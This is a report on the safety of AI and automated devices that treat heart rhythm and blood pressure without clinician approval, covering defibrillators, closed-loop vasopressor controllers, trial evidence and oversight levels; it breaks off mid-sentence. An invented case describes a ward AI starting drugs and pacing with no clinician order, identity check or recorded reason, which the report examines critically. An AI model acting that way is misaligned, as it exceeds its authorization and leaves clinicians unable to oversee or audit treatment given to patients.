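# Safety risks of AI that treats the heart or circulation directly in a medical emergency

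## Automatic treatment in an emergency: the devices and the problem

Autonomous treatment is treatment that a machine starts or changes without a clinician approving that act. Cardiac medicine already relies on it in narrow forms. An implantable defibrillator (ICD) detects dangerous heart rhythms and treats them with pacing or a shock, even while the patient is at work or asleep. An automated external defibrillator (AED), a portable device found in many public buildings, analyzes the rhythm through chest pads and either allows a shock or delivers one itself, so a bystander with little or no training can use it. AI could automate much more. Software connected to a hospital ward's equipment might read the monitors, identify the problem, choose among several treatments and start one before anyone reaches the bed. The safety question is whether software should ever do this, and under what conditions.

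### What fails, and what the machines do about it

In cardiac arrest the heart stops pumping blood. Treatment depends on the electrical fault behind the arrest, which varies. The American Heart Association's *Part 9* (2025), a guideline on advanced life support for adults, covers four states. In ventricular fibrillation the heart's lower chambers quiver without order. In pulseless ventricular tachycardia they contract too fast to produce a pulse. In asystole the monitor shows a flat line. In pulseless electrical activity the trace can look orderly, but the heart does not pump a useful amount of blood.

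A defibrillator helps only with fibrillation and pulseless tachycardia. It sends a current through the chest or directly into the heart, which discharges much of the heart muscle at once and breaks up the circling signals. The heart's natural pacemaker can then take over. In asystole there are no signals to break up, and the patient needs chest compressions and drugs. A shock can set off fibrillation in someone who has a pulse, so the machine has to identify the rhythm correctly before it delivers one.

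Some heart rhythms are dangerous without causing cardiac arrest. When the heart beats so slowly that blood pressure drops, a pacemaker helps by sending small timed pulses, each meant to trigger one beat. The pulses travel through wires in the heart or, in an emergency, through pads on the chest. Many ICDs also use short bursts of pacing to interrupt a fast rhythm before they try a shock.

Apart from electric shocks, "shock" in medicine also means a circulation too weak to supply the organs, because of bleeding, infection or a failing heart, for example. Clinicians track the mean arterial pressure (MAP), the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat, measured in millimeters of mercury (mmHg). To raise it, they often use a vasopressor, a drug such as norepinephrine that narrows the blood vessels, which a pump delivers at a set rate. Alvarado-Sánchez, Abril-Calderón and colleagues (2026)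 note in *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings* that even brief low pressure is associated with kidney injury, heart injury and death, while excessive pressure increases the heart's need for oxygen and the risk of bleeding.

Two patients with the same low MAP may need different treatments, because the cause of the low pressure matters as much as the number. A patient who is bleeding needs blood or fluid. According to *Comparison of Controller Logics for Automating Vasopressor Administration*, a bench study of automated drug delivery, clinicians often turn to vasopressors when such a patient stops responding to transfusion.

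A ventilator moves air with a chosen concentration of oxygen in and out of the lungs of someone who cannot breathe well enough alone. It does not treat the heart rhythm, but circulating blood does little good unless it carries oxygen.

### The cost of waiting

The main reason to let a machine act is to save time. *Association Between Delay to First Shock and Successful First-Shock Ventricular Fibrillation Termination* (2024) covers 3,723 people in an Amsterdam registry that combines patient records with time-stamped defibrillator data. All had collapsed outside hospital in front of a witness, and their first recorded rhythm was ventricular fibrillation. The first shock ended the fibrillation in 93% of patients when it came less than 6 minutes after the emergency call, and in 75% when it came after more than 16 minutes. Each extra minute was associated with a 6% lower probability of leaving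 hospital alive.

That 6% is relative, so a patient with a 50% chance of survival drops to 47% after one more minute, not to 44%. The losses compound, so a ten-minute delay would leave a little over half of the original chance. CARES, a US registry of cardiac arrests, gives a steeper fall of 7 to 10% for every minute without defibrillation or cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), which is chest compressions with or without rescue breaths. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because the CARES figure describes patients receiving neither treatment and the Amsterdam study wasn't limited to such patients.

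The case for treating fibrillation quickly is strong, although the Amsterdam data are observational and patients who wait longer for a shock may differ in other ways from those who get one early. Later shocks succeed less often, which suggests that the heart becomes harder to restart as the minutes pass, in addition to any damage to the brain.

The case for automatic treatment is weaker for low blood pressure, because no comparable minute-by-minute survival curve supports automatic vasopressors. Felippe, Dias and colleagues (2026) do report, in *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems*, that clinicians typically take more than two minutes to respond once pressure falls. A machine could easily respond faster, but how much the patient would gain surely depends on how far the pressure has fallen and why.

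### Closed-loop control

Closed-loop control automatically adjusts a treatment based on continuous measurement of the patient's response. *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), defines it in terms of three components: sensors, control algorithms and actuators. The patient is also part of the loop, because the actuators deliver the treatment and the sensors measure the patient's response to it.

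Suppose a clinician sets a target MAP of 65 mmHg. The sensor, a catheter in an artery, reads 55. The algorithm subtracts the reading from the target to get an error of 10, then uses that error to calculate a faster rate of norepinephrine. The actuator, an infusion pump, delivers the drug at the new rate. The patient's vessels narrow, the pressure rises, and the algorithm repeats the calculation with a new reading. *Closed-Loop Controlled Fluid Administration Systems* (Avital, Snider and colleagues, 2022) describes the same cycle for pumps that give fluid. The algorithm can be a few if-then rules, a formula that accounts for how the error has changed over time, or a detailed model of the body.

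*The dawn of physiological closed-loop ventilation* distinguishes automatic control of the machine from automatic control of the patient's body. A ventilator that holds the oxygen in its gas at the level a clinician chose is controlling only its own output. If it raises the oxygen because the patient's blood oxygen has dropped, the control loop runs through the patient, and the ventilator automates a small clinical judgment.

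The patient is also the least predictable part of the system. People differ in how strongly and quickly they respond to a drug, and the same person responds differently as the illness changes or other treatments start. FDA asks manufacturers to work out the range of these responses for normal and worst-case conditions, and to identify where a device relies on a single measurement when ordinary care would rely on a full assessment of the patient. For example, if a patient is bleeding, a controller that receives only MAP would keep raising the norepinephrine dose when the patient needs blood.

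An ICD or AED is only loosely a closed-loop device. It measures, acts and measures again, but it makes a few large decisions, while a pressure controller makes many small ones. A wrong shock can't be undone, whereas a pressure controller can often correct a small mistake at its next reading.

The FDA guidance gives no specific recommendations for machine learning, in which an algorithm derives its behavior from data, and advises manufacturers to discuss such designs with the agency. It therefore provides terms for describing the kind of AI this report covers but sets no test for it to pass.

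### How much the machine decides

Felippe and colleagues describe degrees of human supervision, from systems that advise, to systems that wait for confirmation, to highly autonomous systems with an emergency override. An override works only if someone is watching, so the scale needs another level for actions that no clinician knows about.

| Level | The clinician's part | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Decides and acts | Software that flags a patient who may have sepsis |
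| Action after confirmation | Approves each act | A pump that proposes a dose and waits |
| Action with a possible override | Watches and can stop it | Automatic norepinephrine in a supervised trial |
| Action with no clinician aware | Learns of it later, if at all | An ICD that shocks a patient at home |

Autonomous treatment begins at the third row of the table. Each step down the table makes treatment faster but removes a check. Confirmation brings back some of the delay that automation was meant to remove, as Felippe and colleagues point out, while high autonomy risks clinicians losing track of what the machine is doing. The person confirming can also be unable to check the whole decision. A bystander who presses the button on a semi-automatic AED can see that nobody is touching the patient, but has no way to judge the heart rhythm.

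The table doesn't show which decisions the machine makes. Avital and colleagues use a separate scale for that. At level one, a person controls everything by hand. At level two, a clinician sets the target and the machine tries to reach it. At level three, the machine also sets the target. At level four, full automation, the machine also chooses the type of therapy and decides when to start and stop it. None of the ten fluid systems in their review went beyond level two.

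A system can rank high on one scale and low on the other. An ICD acts without a clinician's knowledge, but it makes only one narrow decision and delivers treatments that a clinician programmed in advance. An AI that recommends a complete plan for a patient in shock makes far more decisions but doesn't carry them out. Avital and colleagues observe that advisory and autonomous systems can run nearly identical algorithms, and that connecting a pump or removing the approval step can make an advisory system autonomous. A hospital could make that change through the system's settings.

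"Without oversight" is just as slippery, because people use it for three different situations.

- Nobody is present. The patient with an ICD collapses alone on a walk. A clinician chose the device's settings beforehand, so a person did exercise judgment, only earlier.
- Staff are present but unaware. The nurses are down the corridor and the machine acts without telling them. A good alarm would solve much of this.
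- The system acts beyond what anyone authorized it to do. Software with permission to adjust a running infusion starts pacing the heart as well. This can happen in a room full of doctors, and an alarm reveals it without preventing it. Prevention takes a hard limit on what the software can command.

### An invented case

In this invented case, an AI system on a hospital ward at night is connected to the monitors, drug pumps and pacing equipment. One patient already has pacing pads on the chest and a loaded norepinephrine pump on standby. On the monitor, the patient's heart rate and mean arterial pressure fall steeply. The system detects a collapse, starts the norepinephrine and begins pacing. The pulse steadies and the pressure rises again. When the nurses arrive a few minutes later, the patient is conscious and both treatments are still running.

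The staff then read the record. It lists the start times and settings for the pump and the pacing, but no order from a clinician, no check of the patient's identity and no reason for either treatment.

This system is at the far end of both scales above because it chose and started the therapy without any clinician knowing, even though staff were present on the ward. It is unclear whether the system also exceeded its authority, because nobody can find out what authority it had.

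The patient may well owe the machine their life, and most people would probably feel relieved at first, but the hospital can't tell from this good result whether its system would also act on wrong readings. The record would look the same if the readings had come from the patient in the next bed, or from a loose sensor, and the drug had gone into someone whose pressure was normal.

### What is in use in late 2026

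As of October 2026, no device publicly known to be authorized does what the invented system does, though its parts exist separately. Implanted, wearable and wall-mounted automatic defibrillators are routine. Automatic control of norepinephrine has been used on patients mainly in small studies. Alvarado-Sánchez and colleagues found six randomized trials with 215 participants in total, most lasting two to four hours in and around surgery. The machines kept blood pressure closer to a predefined target than clinicians did by hand, but with no demonstrated benefit to patients' health. Felippe and colleagues write that human supervision "remains essential across current platforms."

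AI products that won FDA authorization this year are at the advice level. In May, Bayesian Health (2026) announced clearance for software that continuously monitors hospital patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and leaves the response to clinicians. In July, Autonomous Healthcare (2026) announced authorization for software that analyzes recorded ventilator waveforms for a respiratory therapist to review.

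More ambitious work remains in development. *Fully automated life support* was a feasibility pilot in healthy pigs, whose condition differs greatly from that of a collapsing patient. *Comparison of Controller Logics* tested automatic vasopressors for use before a patient reaches hospital, on a bench platform that joins real hardware to a simulated patient. ARPA-H, a US government health research agency, has started a program called ADVOCATE, which it describes as the "world's first bid to build FDA-authorized clinical AI for cardiovascular care" (ARPA-H, 2026). The program aims to develop AI agents, systems that choose and carry out a series of actions through connected tools or devices. According to TechTarget's *ARPA-H selects 6 teams for agentic cardiovascular AI program* (2026), these agents would adjust heart patients' medication, appointments, diet and exercise, but emergency treatment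 is not among the tasks listed. Applications to the FDA are due within 24 months.

The dispute is therefore about a system that hospitals do not yet have. There are three main views. The first is that a machine may act alone if people have fixed in advance the condition it treats, the treatment it gives and the limits it must keep to. A more permissive view is that AI agents may choose the treatment if a second AI system, called a supervisory agent, monitors them and can flag or block their actions. The third is that a clinician should still make the decision. People who hold these views disagree on five questions: whether the system has the right patient, whether its signals are accurate, how anyone can audit a recovery that nobody can explain, what evidence would justify removing the clinician, and who in the hospital is accountable for what the machine does.

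## The case for automatic treatment within fixed limits

Defibrillators and drug controllers have treated the heart for decades without anyone approving each treatment. The engineers who build them argue that these machines have little to decide once people have fixed the condition, the treatment and the limits. A task that narrow has a right answer, so engineers can test a defibrillator by running it on thousands of recorded heart rhythms and counting its mistakes. Testing a machine whose instruction was "keep this patient alive" would be much harder.

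### How an implanted defibrillator decides

An ICD usually sits under the skin below the collarbone, with a wire running through a vein into the right ventricle, one of the heart's two lower chambers. A clinician programs it when it is implanted and can change the settings later by radio. The steps below are typical, but the numbers vary by manufacturer and patient.

1. Electrodes near the tip of the wire pick up the voltage that spreads through the ventricle with each beat, and the device registers a beat when the voltage crosses a threshold. The threshold jumps after each beat and then falls, so the device avoids counting one beat twice but can still detect the small, ragged waves of fibrillation.
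2. It measures the interval from each beat to the next in milliseconds. Dividing 60,000 by the interval gives the heart rate, so 800 milliseconds means 75 beats per minute and 320 means about 188.
3. It counts the short intervals. With a cutoff of 320 milliseconds, a device might wait until 30 of the last 40 intervals fall below it, which takes ten seconds or so. A few stray beats can't trigger treatment that way. The ten permitted misses matter because some waves of fibrillation are too small to register.
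4. It checks where the rhythm comes from. A fast rhythm that starts in the upper chambers, during exercise for example, rarely needs a shock. A gradual start suggests exercise, and an irregular rhythm suggests atrial fibrillation, in which the upper chambers quiver. If the shape of the beats matches a stored copy of the patient's normal beat, the rhythm probably began above the ventricles. Devices with a second wire in the upper chambers can also compare the two rates, because ventricles that beat faster than the upper chambers must be driving themselves. At the fastest rates many devices skip these checks.
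5. For a fast but regular ventricular rhythm, it usually tries pacing first. Such a rhythm often comes from an electrical signal circling a scar. A common setting delivers eight pulses at 88% of the measured interval, slightly faster than the rhythm itself. If a pulse excites the tissue ahead of the circling signal, the signal runs into muscle that can't respond yet and dies out.
6. If the rhythm continues, the device charges a capacitor from its battery, which takes several seconds. Some devices pace during the charge to save time.
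7. It measures a few more intervals before the shock. If the rhythm has ended by itself, the device withholds the shock.
8. It sends the shock between the wire and its own metal case, then goes back to sensing. If the rhythm persists it shocks again, up to a fixed number of times, and it stores a recording of the episode.

Each step compares a measurement with a number that someone chose beforehand. A cardiologist reading the stored recording can therefore usually find the comparison that led to a shock, including needless shocks caused by a damaged wire, whereas the record in the invented case contains no such comparison.

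### Whether the devices save lives

Large randomized trials of ICDs have measured survival. Bardy, Lee and colleagues (2005), in *Amiodarone or an Implantable Cardioverter–Defibrillator for Congestive Heart Failure*, enrolled 2,521 patients with heart failure whose main pumping chamber pushed out 35% or less of its blood with each beat. All received standard treatment. One third also received a placebo, one third an ICD, and one third amiodarone, a drug that steadies the heart's rhythm. The investigators deliberately limited the ICD to treating rhythms of 187 beats per minute or faster, and only with shocks, without trying pacing first.

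Over a median of almost four years, 29% of the placebo group died, compared with 28% of the amiodarone group and 22% of the ICD group. At five years, mortality was 7.2 percentage points lower with an ICD than with placebo, or roughly one death prevented for every 14 devices implanted. The ICD used a simple rule to deliver one treatment, and it reduced deaths when amiodarone given under medical supervision did not.

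The comparison favors the ICD in one respect, because nobody can station a cardiologist beside a patient for four years and the alternative was an ambulance that would often arrive too late. The trial shows that automatic treatment is better than having nobody there to treat the patient. On a hospital ward, where a nurse might reach the bed in two minutes, the gain from automation is smaller, and the trial did not measure it.

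An AED divides the work between a bystander and the machine. The bystander first decides that someone has collapsed and isn't breathing normally, then sticks the pads on the bare chest. The machine checks the pads' electrical contact, analyzes the rate, size and shape of the waves in several seconds of the heart's signal, and determines whether a shock is needed. The bystander makes sure that nobody is touching the patient and, on most models, presses the shock button. The bystander also supplies context, since an AED can't check for a pulse or tell whether the patient is awake.

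An AED's decision to shock or not is easy to score. In *Automatic External Defibrillators for Public Access Defibrillation*, written for the American Heart Association, Kerber, Becker and colleagues (1997) set performance goals for the devices. An AED should call for a shock in more than 90% of recordings of coarse ventricular fibrillation, the kind with large waves, and withhold it in more than 99% of recordings of a normal rhythm. The stricter figure makes sense because the machine analyzes the rhythm again after a couple of minutes of CPR and can catch fibrillation it missed, but it can't undo a needless shock.

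The Public Access Defibrillation Trial Investigators (2004), in *Public-Access Defibrillation and Survival after Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested whether laypeople could save lives with automated external defibrillators (AEDs). They randomized 993 sites, including shopping malls and apartment complexes, in 24 North American regions. More than 19,000 volunteers were trained in CPR, and those at half of the sites also learned to use an AED.

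At the sites with AEDs, 30 of 128 people treated for cardiac arrest left hospital alive, compared with 15 of 107 at the other sites. The investigators found no inappropriate shocks. The numbers are small, and only two of the survivors collapsed in residential buildings, so the result applies mostly to public places. It is still good evidence that a machine can read a heart rhythm in place of an expert, provided a person has already recognized the emergency.

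### A rule for raising blood pressure

Like a defibrillator, a blood pressure controller has to decide whether to act, but it also has to decide how much drug to give, and keep deciding for as long as the patient needs the drug. Engineers again use a short rule with limits.

Felippe and colleagues give one that researchers have used during cesarean deliveries. Spinal anesthesia relaxes the mother's blood vessels and her pressure can drop within minutes, so a pump gives phenylephrine, a vasopressor, according to this formula:

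rate = (10 − error%) × 3 mL/h, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 60

The error is the percentage by which the woman's systolic pressure, the peak pressure of each heartbeat, differs from her baseline. It is negative when her pressure is below baseline. For a woman with a baseline of 120 mmHg, the rule works out as follows.

| Systolic pressure | Error | Calculation | Pump rate |
|---|---|---|---|
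| 96 mmHg | −20% | (10 + 20) × 3 = 90 | 60 mL/h (the maximum) |
| 108 mmHg | −10% | (10 + 10) × 3 = 60 | 60 mL/h |
| 120 mmHg | 0% | (10 − 0) × 3 = 30 | 30 mL/h |
| 132 mmHg | +10% | (10 − 10) × 3 = 0 | 0 mL/h |

This is proportional control, so within the limits each extra percent of error changes the rate by 3 mL/h. The pump keeps running at baseline because the anesthetic is still lowering the pressure. At the drug's usual strength, the maximum of 60 mL/h delivers 100 micrograms a minute. Researchers also set the program to stop the drug whenever the heart rate fell below 50, because phenylephrine tends to slow the heart.

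The maximum protects a patient from a runaway dose, but it also limits how far the pump can respond to falling pressure. At 20% below baseline, the formula calculates 90 mL/h and the pump gives 60. If the woman is bleeding, the pump keeps giving her 60 mL/h of the wrong treatment. The maximum limits the harm from the drug but not from the blood loss, so the rule needs an alarm for when the pump has reached its maximum and the pressure is still falling.

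*Closed-Loop Pharmacologic Control of Blood Pressure* (Baykuziyev, Khan and colleagues, 2023) reports that automated phenylephrine kept more readings within 20% of baseline than manual control did, with no significant difference in episodes of low or high pressure. The improvement was slight, from 95% of readings to 97% in the larger comparison, but staff intervened a median of 2 times per patient instead of 10.

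The timing of the dose also mattered. The cuff in these studies took a reading about once a minute. When the computer gave each minute's worth of drug as a single quick dose, the typical distance from baseline was 4.4%, compared with 5.4% for a continuous infusion. Felippe and colleagues suggest that the quick doses synchronized the drug with the readings.

### What the integral and derivative terms add

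A proportional rule can hold a patient's blood pressure steady but below baseline. Suppose the rule gives 30 mL/h at baseline, and that is too little to keep one woman's pressure there. As her pressure falls, the rule raises the rate until the drug stops the fall, perhaps at 5% below baseline and 45 mL/h. The rule can't bring her back to baseline, because it would cut the rate to 30 mL/h there and her pressure would fall again.

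Controllers for norepinephrine deal with this by adding two more terms. In a proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controller, the usual definition of the error is the target minus the reading, so a low pressure now gives a positive error:

rate = P × (error now) + I × (sum of past errors) + D × (speed at which the error is changing)

P, I and D are fixed numbers that engineers tune for the drug and the patients. The integral term, which contains I, grows as long as the pressure stays below the target. In the example above, it would keep raising the rate until the pressure reached the target, and the accumulated sum would then hold the rate steady.

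Automatic treatment is an old idea. Baykuziyev and colleagues describe a controller from 1977 that gave nitroprusside, a drug that lowers blood pressure, to a patient whose dangerously high pressure had resisted other treatment. An 8-bit microprocessor read the patient's pressure every two seconds and set the infusion rate in proportion to the gap between the measured and target pressures. After each reading, it also moved its base rate slightly up or down, which amounts to an integral term. The patient switched to tablets after six days.

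The derivative term responds to how fast the pressure is changing. It adds drug when pressure is dropping fast, before the error has grown large, and eases off early when pressure is climbing fast toward the target, which reduces overshoot. It also reacts to noise, because a jittery signal looks like a series of very fast changes.

The integral term can cause a fault called integral windup. If a syringe runs empty for ten minutes while the patient's pressure sits 20 mmHg below target, the controller adds 20 to its sum every minute and ends up with an extra 200. A nurse changes the syringe and the pressure returns to target, but the sum keeps the infusion rate high and falls only while the pressure is above target. At 10 mmHg above target, removing the extra 200 would take 20 minutes. The remedy is to stop adding to the sum whenever the pump is at its limit or the readings are missing. Felippe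 and colleagues count this safeguard, along with caps on how fast the dose can change, among the core safety mechanisms of such a system.

Delay can also destabilize a controller that works well in theory. According to Felippe and colleagues, a full cycle from pressure change to drug effect takes 10 to 30 seconds with a catheter in an artery and 2 to 4 minutes with an arm cuff. A controller tuned for the shorter delay would keep adding drug on the slower equipment because the effect of its last dose hadn't shown up yet. The fixed limits therefore have to cover the particular monitor and pump as well as the formula, and a hospital that replaces either device has to test the combination as a new system.

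### The norepinephrine trials

*Tight control of mean arterial pressure using a closed loop system* (Coeckelenbergh, Soucy-Proulx and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial of 53 patients at two French hospitals in 2021 and early 2022. All had just had major abdominal surgery, a liver transplant in three quarters of cases, and were still asleep on a ventilator. For two hours, either a nurse or the controller adjusted each patient's norepinephrine to hold mean arterial pressure between 80 and 90 mmHg. The controller ran on a laptop connected to the monitor and a syringe pump.

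The median patient on the controller spent 80% of the time in the target range and 1% below 80 mmHg, compared with 42% and 26% with a nurse. The nurses' result is fairly normal, since Felippe and colleagues cite observational data in which patients on norepinephrine spent about half of their treatment time outside the target.

The gap of 1% against 26% needs careful interpretation because 80 mmHg is a high floor. Coeckelenbergh and colleagues acknowledge that routine targets are lower and that the nurses may have been used to them. The median share of time spent below 65 mmHg, a more common danger threshold, was zero in both groups, although a quarter of the patients with a nurse spent at least 4% of the time below it. Staff on an ordinary ward would probably have tolerated most of the low pressure that the machine prevented.

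The earlier cardiac trial is more convincing on this point. In *Control of Postoperative Hypotension Using a Closed-Loop System for Norepinephrine Infusion*, Desebbe, Rinehart and colleagues (2022) randomized 40 patients after heart surgery to a controller or nurses, with a target blood pressure of 65 to 75 mmHg. Over two hours, pressure was below 65 for 1.4% of the time with the controller (about 2 minutes) and 12.5% with nurses (about 15 minutes). Pressure was above the target with norepinephrine still running for 3% of the time with the controller and 21% with nurses.

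The likely reason is that the controller adjusted the infusion far more often. It changed the rate 581 times in two hours, about once every 12 seconds, while the nurses changed it 13 times. A nurse with other work to do could not make changes that often.

Both trials measured blood pressure control in intensive care, under supervision. In the abdominal trial, an investigator stayed in the room throughout for safety. The controller never failed in that trial, so it provides no evidence of how a failure would affect an unattended patient. Neither result is evidence about survival. The abdominal trial found no effect on recovery, but it was too small and too short to detect one. Unlike someone who collapses on a ward, the patients had arterial catheters in place, the cause of their low blood pressure was known, and a team had already managed their fluids.

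Independent confirmation would also help, because three of the abdominal trial's investigators are part owners of Sironis, the company that developed the controller, and all three worked on the cardiac trial. Sironis did not fund the abdominal trial.

The newest animal work is at an earlier stage than these trials. *Automatic Blood Pressure Control in an Animal Model* (2026), an abstract from an emergency medicine meeting in May, describes a PID controller that lowered blood pressure with the drug clevidipine in one anesthetized pig. Over eight runs, it took an average of 3.4 minutes to bring the pressure within 5 mmHg of the target, and overshot by an average of 3.5 mmHg. The researchers adjusted the tuning between runs, so the result shows that such a controller can be tuned to one pig, but not whether the same settings would work in another.

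Ventilators have the longest history of closed-loop control. *The dawn of physiological closed-loop ventilation*, a 2020 review, starts with a 1950s iron lung that adjusted itself to the carbon dioxide in a patient's breath. Nearly seventy years later, every carbon dioxide controller in the review was still a proof of concept. Three oxygen controllers for newborns, however, had reached the market, and in studies that compared time at the oxygen target, the automatic systems matched or beat the staff. The review also identifies a danger that applies to blood pressure control. A controller aiming for a carbon dioxide target may deliver breaths large enough to injure the lungs, so many modern ventilators put hard limits on volume and pressure, regardless of the target.

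### Whether more elaborate logic is safer

One criticism of rules this simple is that they use only the current blood pressure. An experienced anesthetist also looks at where the pressure is heading, and a controller that did the same might catch a fall sooner. Researchers in Singapore built such a controller and compared it with their own simpler version.

The simpler system, DIVA, uses two drugs. When systolic pressure is below baseline, it gives phenylephrine if the heart rate is above 60, or ephedrine, which also speeds up the heart, if the rate is below 60. The dose doubles once the pressure falls more than 10% below baseline. Each dose takes 30 seconds, and the system waits 10 seconds before it can give another. In an earlier trial, low blood pressure was less common with DIVA than with standard care, though almost 40% of the women still had at least one episode.

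The advanced version, ADIVA, started giving small doses while the pressure was still up to 10% above baseline, and added a third, larger dose for pressures more than 20% below it. It also calculated the trend over the previous ten seconds, giving the drug within 4.5 to 13.5 seconds if the pressure was falling and over 30 seconds if it was rising.

Tan, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating an advanced double intravenous vasopressor automated system to treat hypotension*, randomized women having planned cesarean deliveries to one of two systems and analyzed 94 of them. Error is the typical distance between a woman's blood pressure and her baseline, above or below, in percent. Wobble is how far her pressure typically swings around its own middle value. A pressure that stayed at 5% above baseline would have an error of 5% and no wobble.

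ADIVA did worse than DIVA on both measures. The error was 13.1% with ADIVA and 9.5% with DIVA, and the wobble was 8.3% and 6.3%. Readings more than 20% below baseline made up 8.8% of the total with ADIVA and 5.8% with DIVA. About four in five women in each group had at least one such reading, and the difference between the groups was not significant. Nausea and vomiting were about equally common in both groups.

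The reported pH values for blood from the babies' umbilical arteries almost certainly contain an error. They average 6.9 for ADIVA and 5.8 for DIVA, which seems to favor ADIVA because a higher pH is less acidic. But a healthy newborn has a pH of about 7.3, and these babies scored 9 out of 10 on the standard check at birth.

Felippe and colleagues blame the trend calculation. ADIVA took its readings from a finger cuff, whose signal is noisier than an arterial catheter's, and they argue that the system treated noise as real changes and responded too strongly. That is plausible, but the trial can't confirm it because all three changes were introduced together. Tan and colleagues point to the early doses as well as the fast ones. Giving a vasopressor to a woman whose pressure is already above baseline tends to push it further above, whether or not the signal is noisy.

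The result is still evidence against assuming that more logic makes a system safer. Each of ADIVA's changes had a sensible clinical reason, and its developers knew the simpler system very well. They had planned the trial around an expected drop in the share of women with low blood pressure from 39% to 13.5%. They found out that the upgrade had made control worse only by comparing the two systems directly.

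Simple rules don't always perform best. Felippe and colleagues also describe CLAPS, which adjusts four drugs at once during heart surgery. It kept MAP within 20% of the target for 79% of the operation, compared with 66% under manual control. But CLAPS was tested against people, whereas ADIVA was tested against a simpler machine. CLAPS also needed extensive setup and constant oversight.

### More measurements and more drugs

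Tuning can't help a pressure controller recognize bleeding, so engineers who favor fixed limits would add a second measurement. Leaving aside the small pressure in the veins, MAP is the flow of blood from the heart multiplied by the resistance of the vessels. A healthy person might have a flow of 5 liters a minute and a resistance of 16 units, which gives 80 mmHg. A patient with a severe infection might have a flow of 6.25 and a resistance of 8, while a bleeding patient might have a flow of 2.5 and a resistance of 20. Both have a MAP of 50, but the infected patient needs a vasopressor and the bleeding patient needs volume. A controller that also measures flow can tell them apart.

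Baykuziyev and colleagues describe an experiment in dogs that took this approach. The researchers gave the dogs a bacterial toxin to imitate septic shock. Their system used the pressures and blood flow to calculate the resistance of the vessels and the volume of blood available to fill the heart. One controller then corrected the resistance with norepinephrine, while another corrected the volume with fluid. Together they held pressure and flow at their targets. The method relied on an estimated pressure in the lung circulation that nobody had checked in animals with this condition. A patient whose heart muscle was also failing would need another controller.

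NTT Research, a division of the Japanese telecommunications company NTT, wants to go much further with its Autonomous Closed-Loop Intervention System (ACIS), which is meant for the days after a heart attack or a sudden episode of heart failure, once doctors have dealt with any blocked artery. In *Scientists are developing a 'self-driving' device that helps patients recover*, the laboratory's director, Joe Alexander, tells Lanese that a clinician would enter the desired blood flow, heart rate, arterial pressure and pressure in the heart's left upper chamber. The system would then control several syringes at once, giving drugs that strengthen the heartbeat, drugs that open the vessels so that the heart pushes against less resistance, and drugs that remove excess fluid. It would aim for the clinician's targets while keeping the heart's oxygen use as low as possible, so that the muscle can rest.

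To give several drugs together, the system has to predict how they will interact in the particular patient. It uses what NTT calls a digital twin, which Alexander describes as a set of equations for the pressures and flows in the circulation. R&D World's *Heart attacks remain a leading cause of death* reports that the model works like an electrical circuit and that its builders chose known physiology over a deep-learning "black box". The software first finds the virtual patients who most resemble the real one, then corrects its equations as the real patient responds. Because engineers can inspect such a model, ACIS is closer to a PID controller than to an AI agent.

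The evidence so far comes from dogs. Alexander says the system corrected blood flow and pressure in animals with induced heart failure, and he expects about three more years of animal work before the first human tests. In those tests, ACIS would only recommend doses, and a doctor would decide on each one. The virtual patients are also unfinished. NTT Research (2025) announced last November that it had matched its model to published values for healthy people and built virtual populations for two types of heart failure, but was still working to put those populations into use.

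Alexander predicts that ACIS will outperform cardiologists, and his team plans to test this in animals by comparing damage to the heart muscle. A smaller study in pigs shows how to make such a comparison fair, because its physicians had no other task to distract them. Baykuziyev and colleagues report that an automated phenylephrine system controlled blood pressure more precisely than those physicians did, though the study had too few animals for statistical proof. A comparison with doctors treating several patients at once would also be useful, but any advantage for the system would partly reflect staffing.

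ACIS also fits the idea of fixed limits only loosely. The clinician still sets the targets, so it is at the same level as a simple norepinephrine pump on the scale that Avital and colleagues use. But many combinations of drugs could meet the targets for blood flow and pressure, and the software would choose among them. For the limits to restrict treatment as much as they do in an ICD, someone would have to cap each drug separately and test the combinations that those caps allow.

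The invented case raises the same difficulty with only two treatments. Under this view, the ward system could have acted just as fast, but a doctor would have entered a MAP target, a maximum norepinephrine rate and a heart rate at which to start pacing before the night began. If a slow heartbeat was the only thing wrong with the patient, pacing alone would have restored the blood pressure, and the norepinephrine, started by a separate rule that was also within its limits, might have driven it too high. Someone would have to write another rule about which treatment goes first and how long the other waits. A system with ten treatments would have 45 such pairs to consider.

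## The case for AI agents that choose the treatment

Rules for pairs of treatments may not be enough, because a patient in shock may need three or four treatments at once. If each of ten treatments can be on or off, there are 1,024 combinations, and nobody can write and test a rule for every one. People who favor AI agents conclude that an agent should work out the treatment from the patient's condition while a second AI checks its choices.

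The best argument for these agents is that organs affect each other. A ventilator can keep some pressure in the lungs at the end of each breath, which holds the air sacs open and raises blood oxygen. The same pressure squeezes the large veins in the chest, so less blood returns to the heart and MAP can fall. A norepinephrine controller would respond by giving more of the drug, while a ventilator with an oxygen target would leave the pressure unchanged. Both machines would be within their limits, but the right treatment might be to lower the pressure in the lungs. A doctor can work that out by looking at both machines together, and an agent connected to both could, in principle, do the same.

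In the invented case, fixed rules would have used only the heart rate and MAP, while an agent could also have read the evening's blood results. If they showed a very high potassium level, which can slow the heart, the patient would have needed calcium, and pacing might not have worked.

Doctors who can make such judgments are scarce. According to the web page for ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE*, a program on AI agents for heart care, nearly half of US counties lack a cardiologist. In a small hospital at night, a nurse may reach the bed within two minutes while the nearest intensive care specialist is an hour away. An agent there should be compared with a nurse following a written protocol or a specialist on a video link, either of which may be easier to outperform than a specialist at the bedside.

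The timing and order of treatments also matter. *Clinical Application of Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Critical Care Medicine*, an editorial, points out that each decision about fluid in sepsis depends on how the patient responded to the last dose, so no fixed plan suits everyone. Researchers have tried to learn better plans from past patients' records.

### Learning a treatment policy from hospital records

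The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which software learns which actions lead to the best long-term result by analyzing the consequences of many actions. It produces a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state the patient might be in.

*Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* describes a typical design for sepsis. The state consists of the patient's background, blood results, vital signs and fluid balance. The action is one of 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels. The reward comes at the end of the record and is positive if the patient survived.

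A reward that arrives days later doesn't show which of the earlier doses helped. A common solution is to estimate a value for each action in each state:

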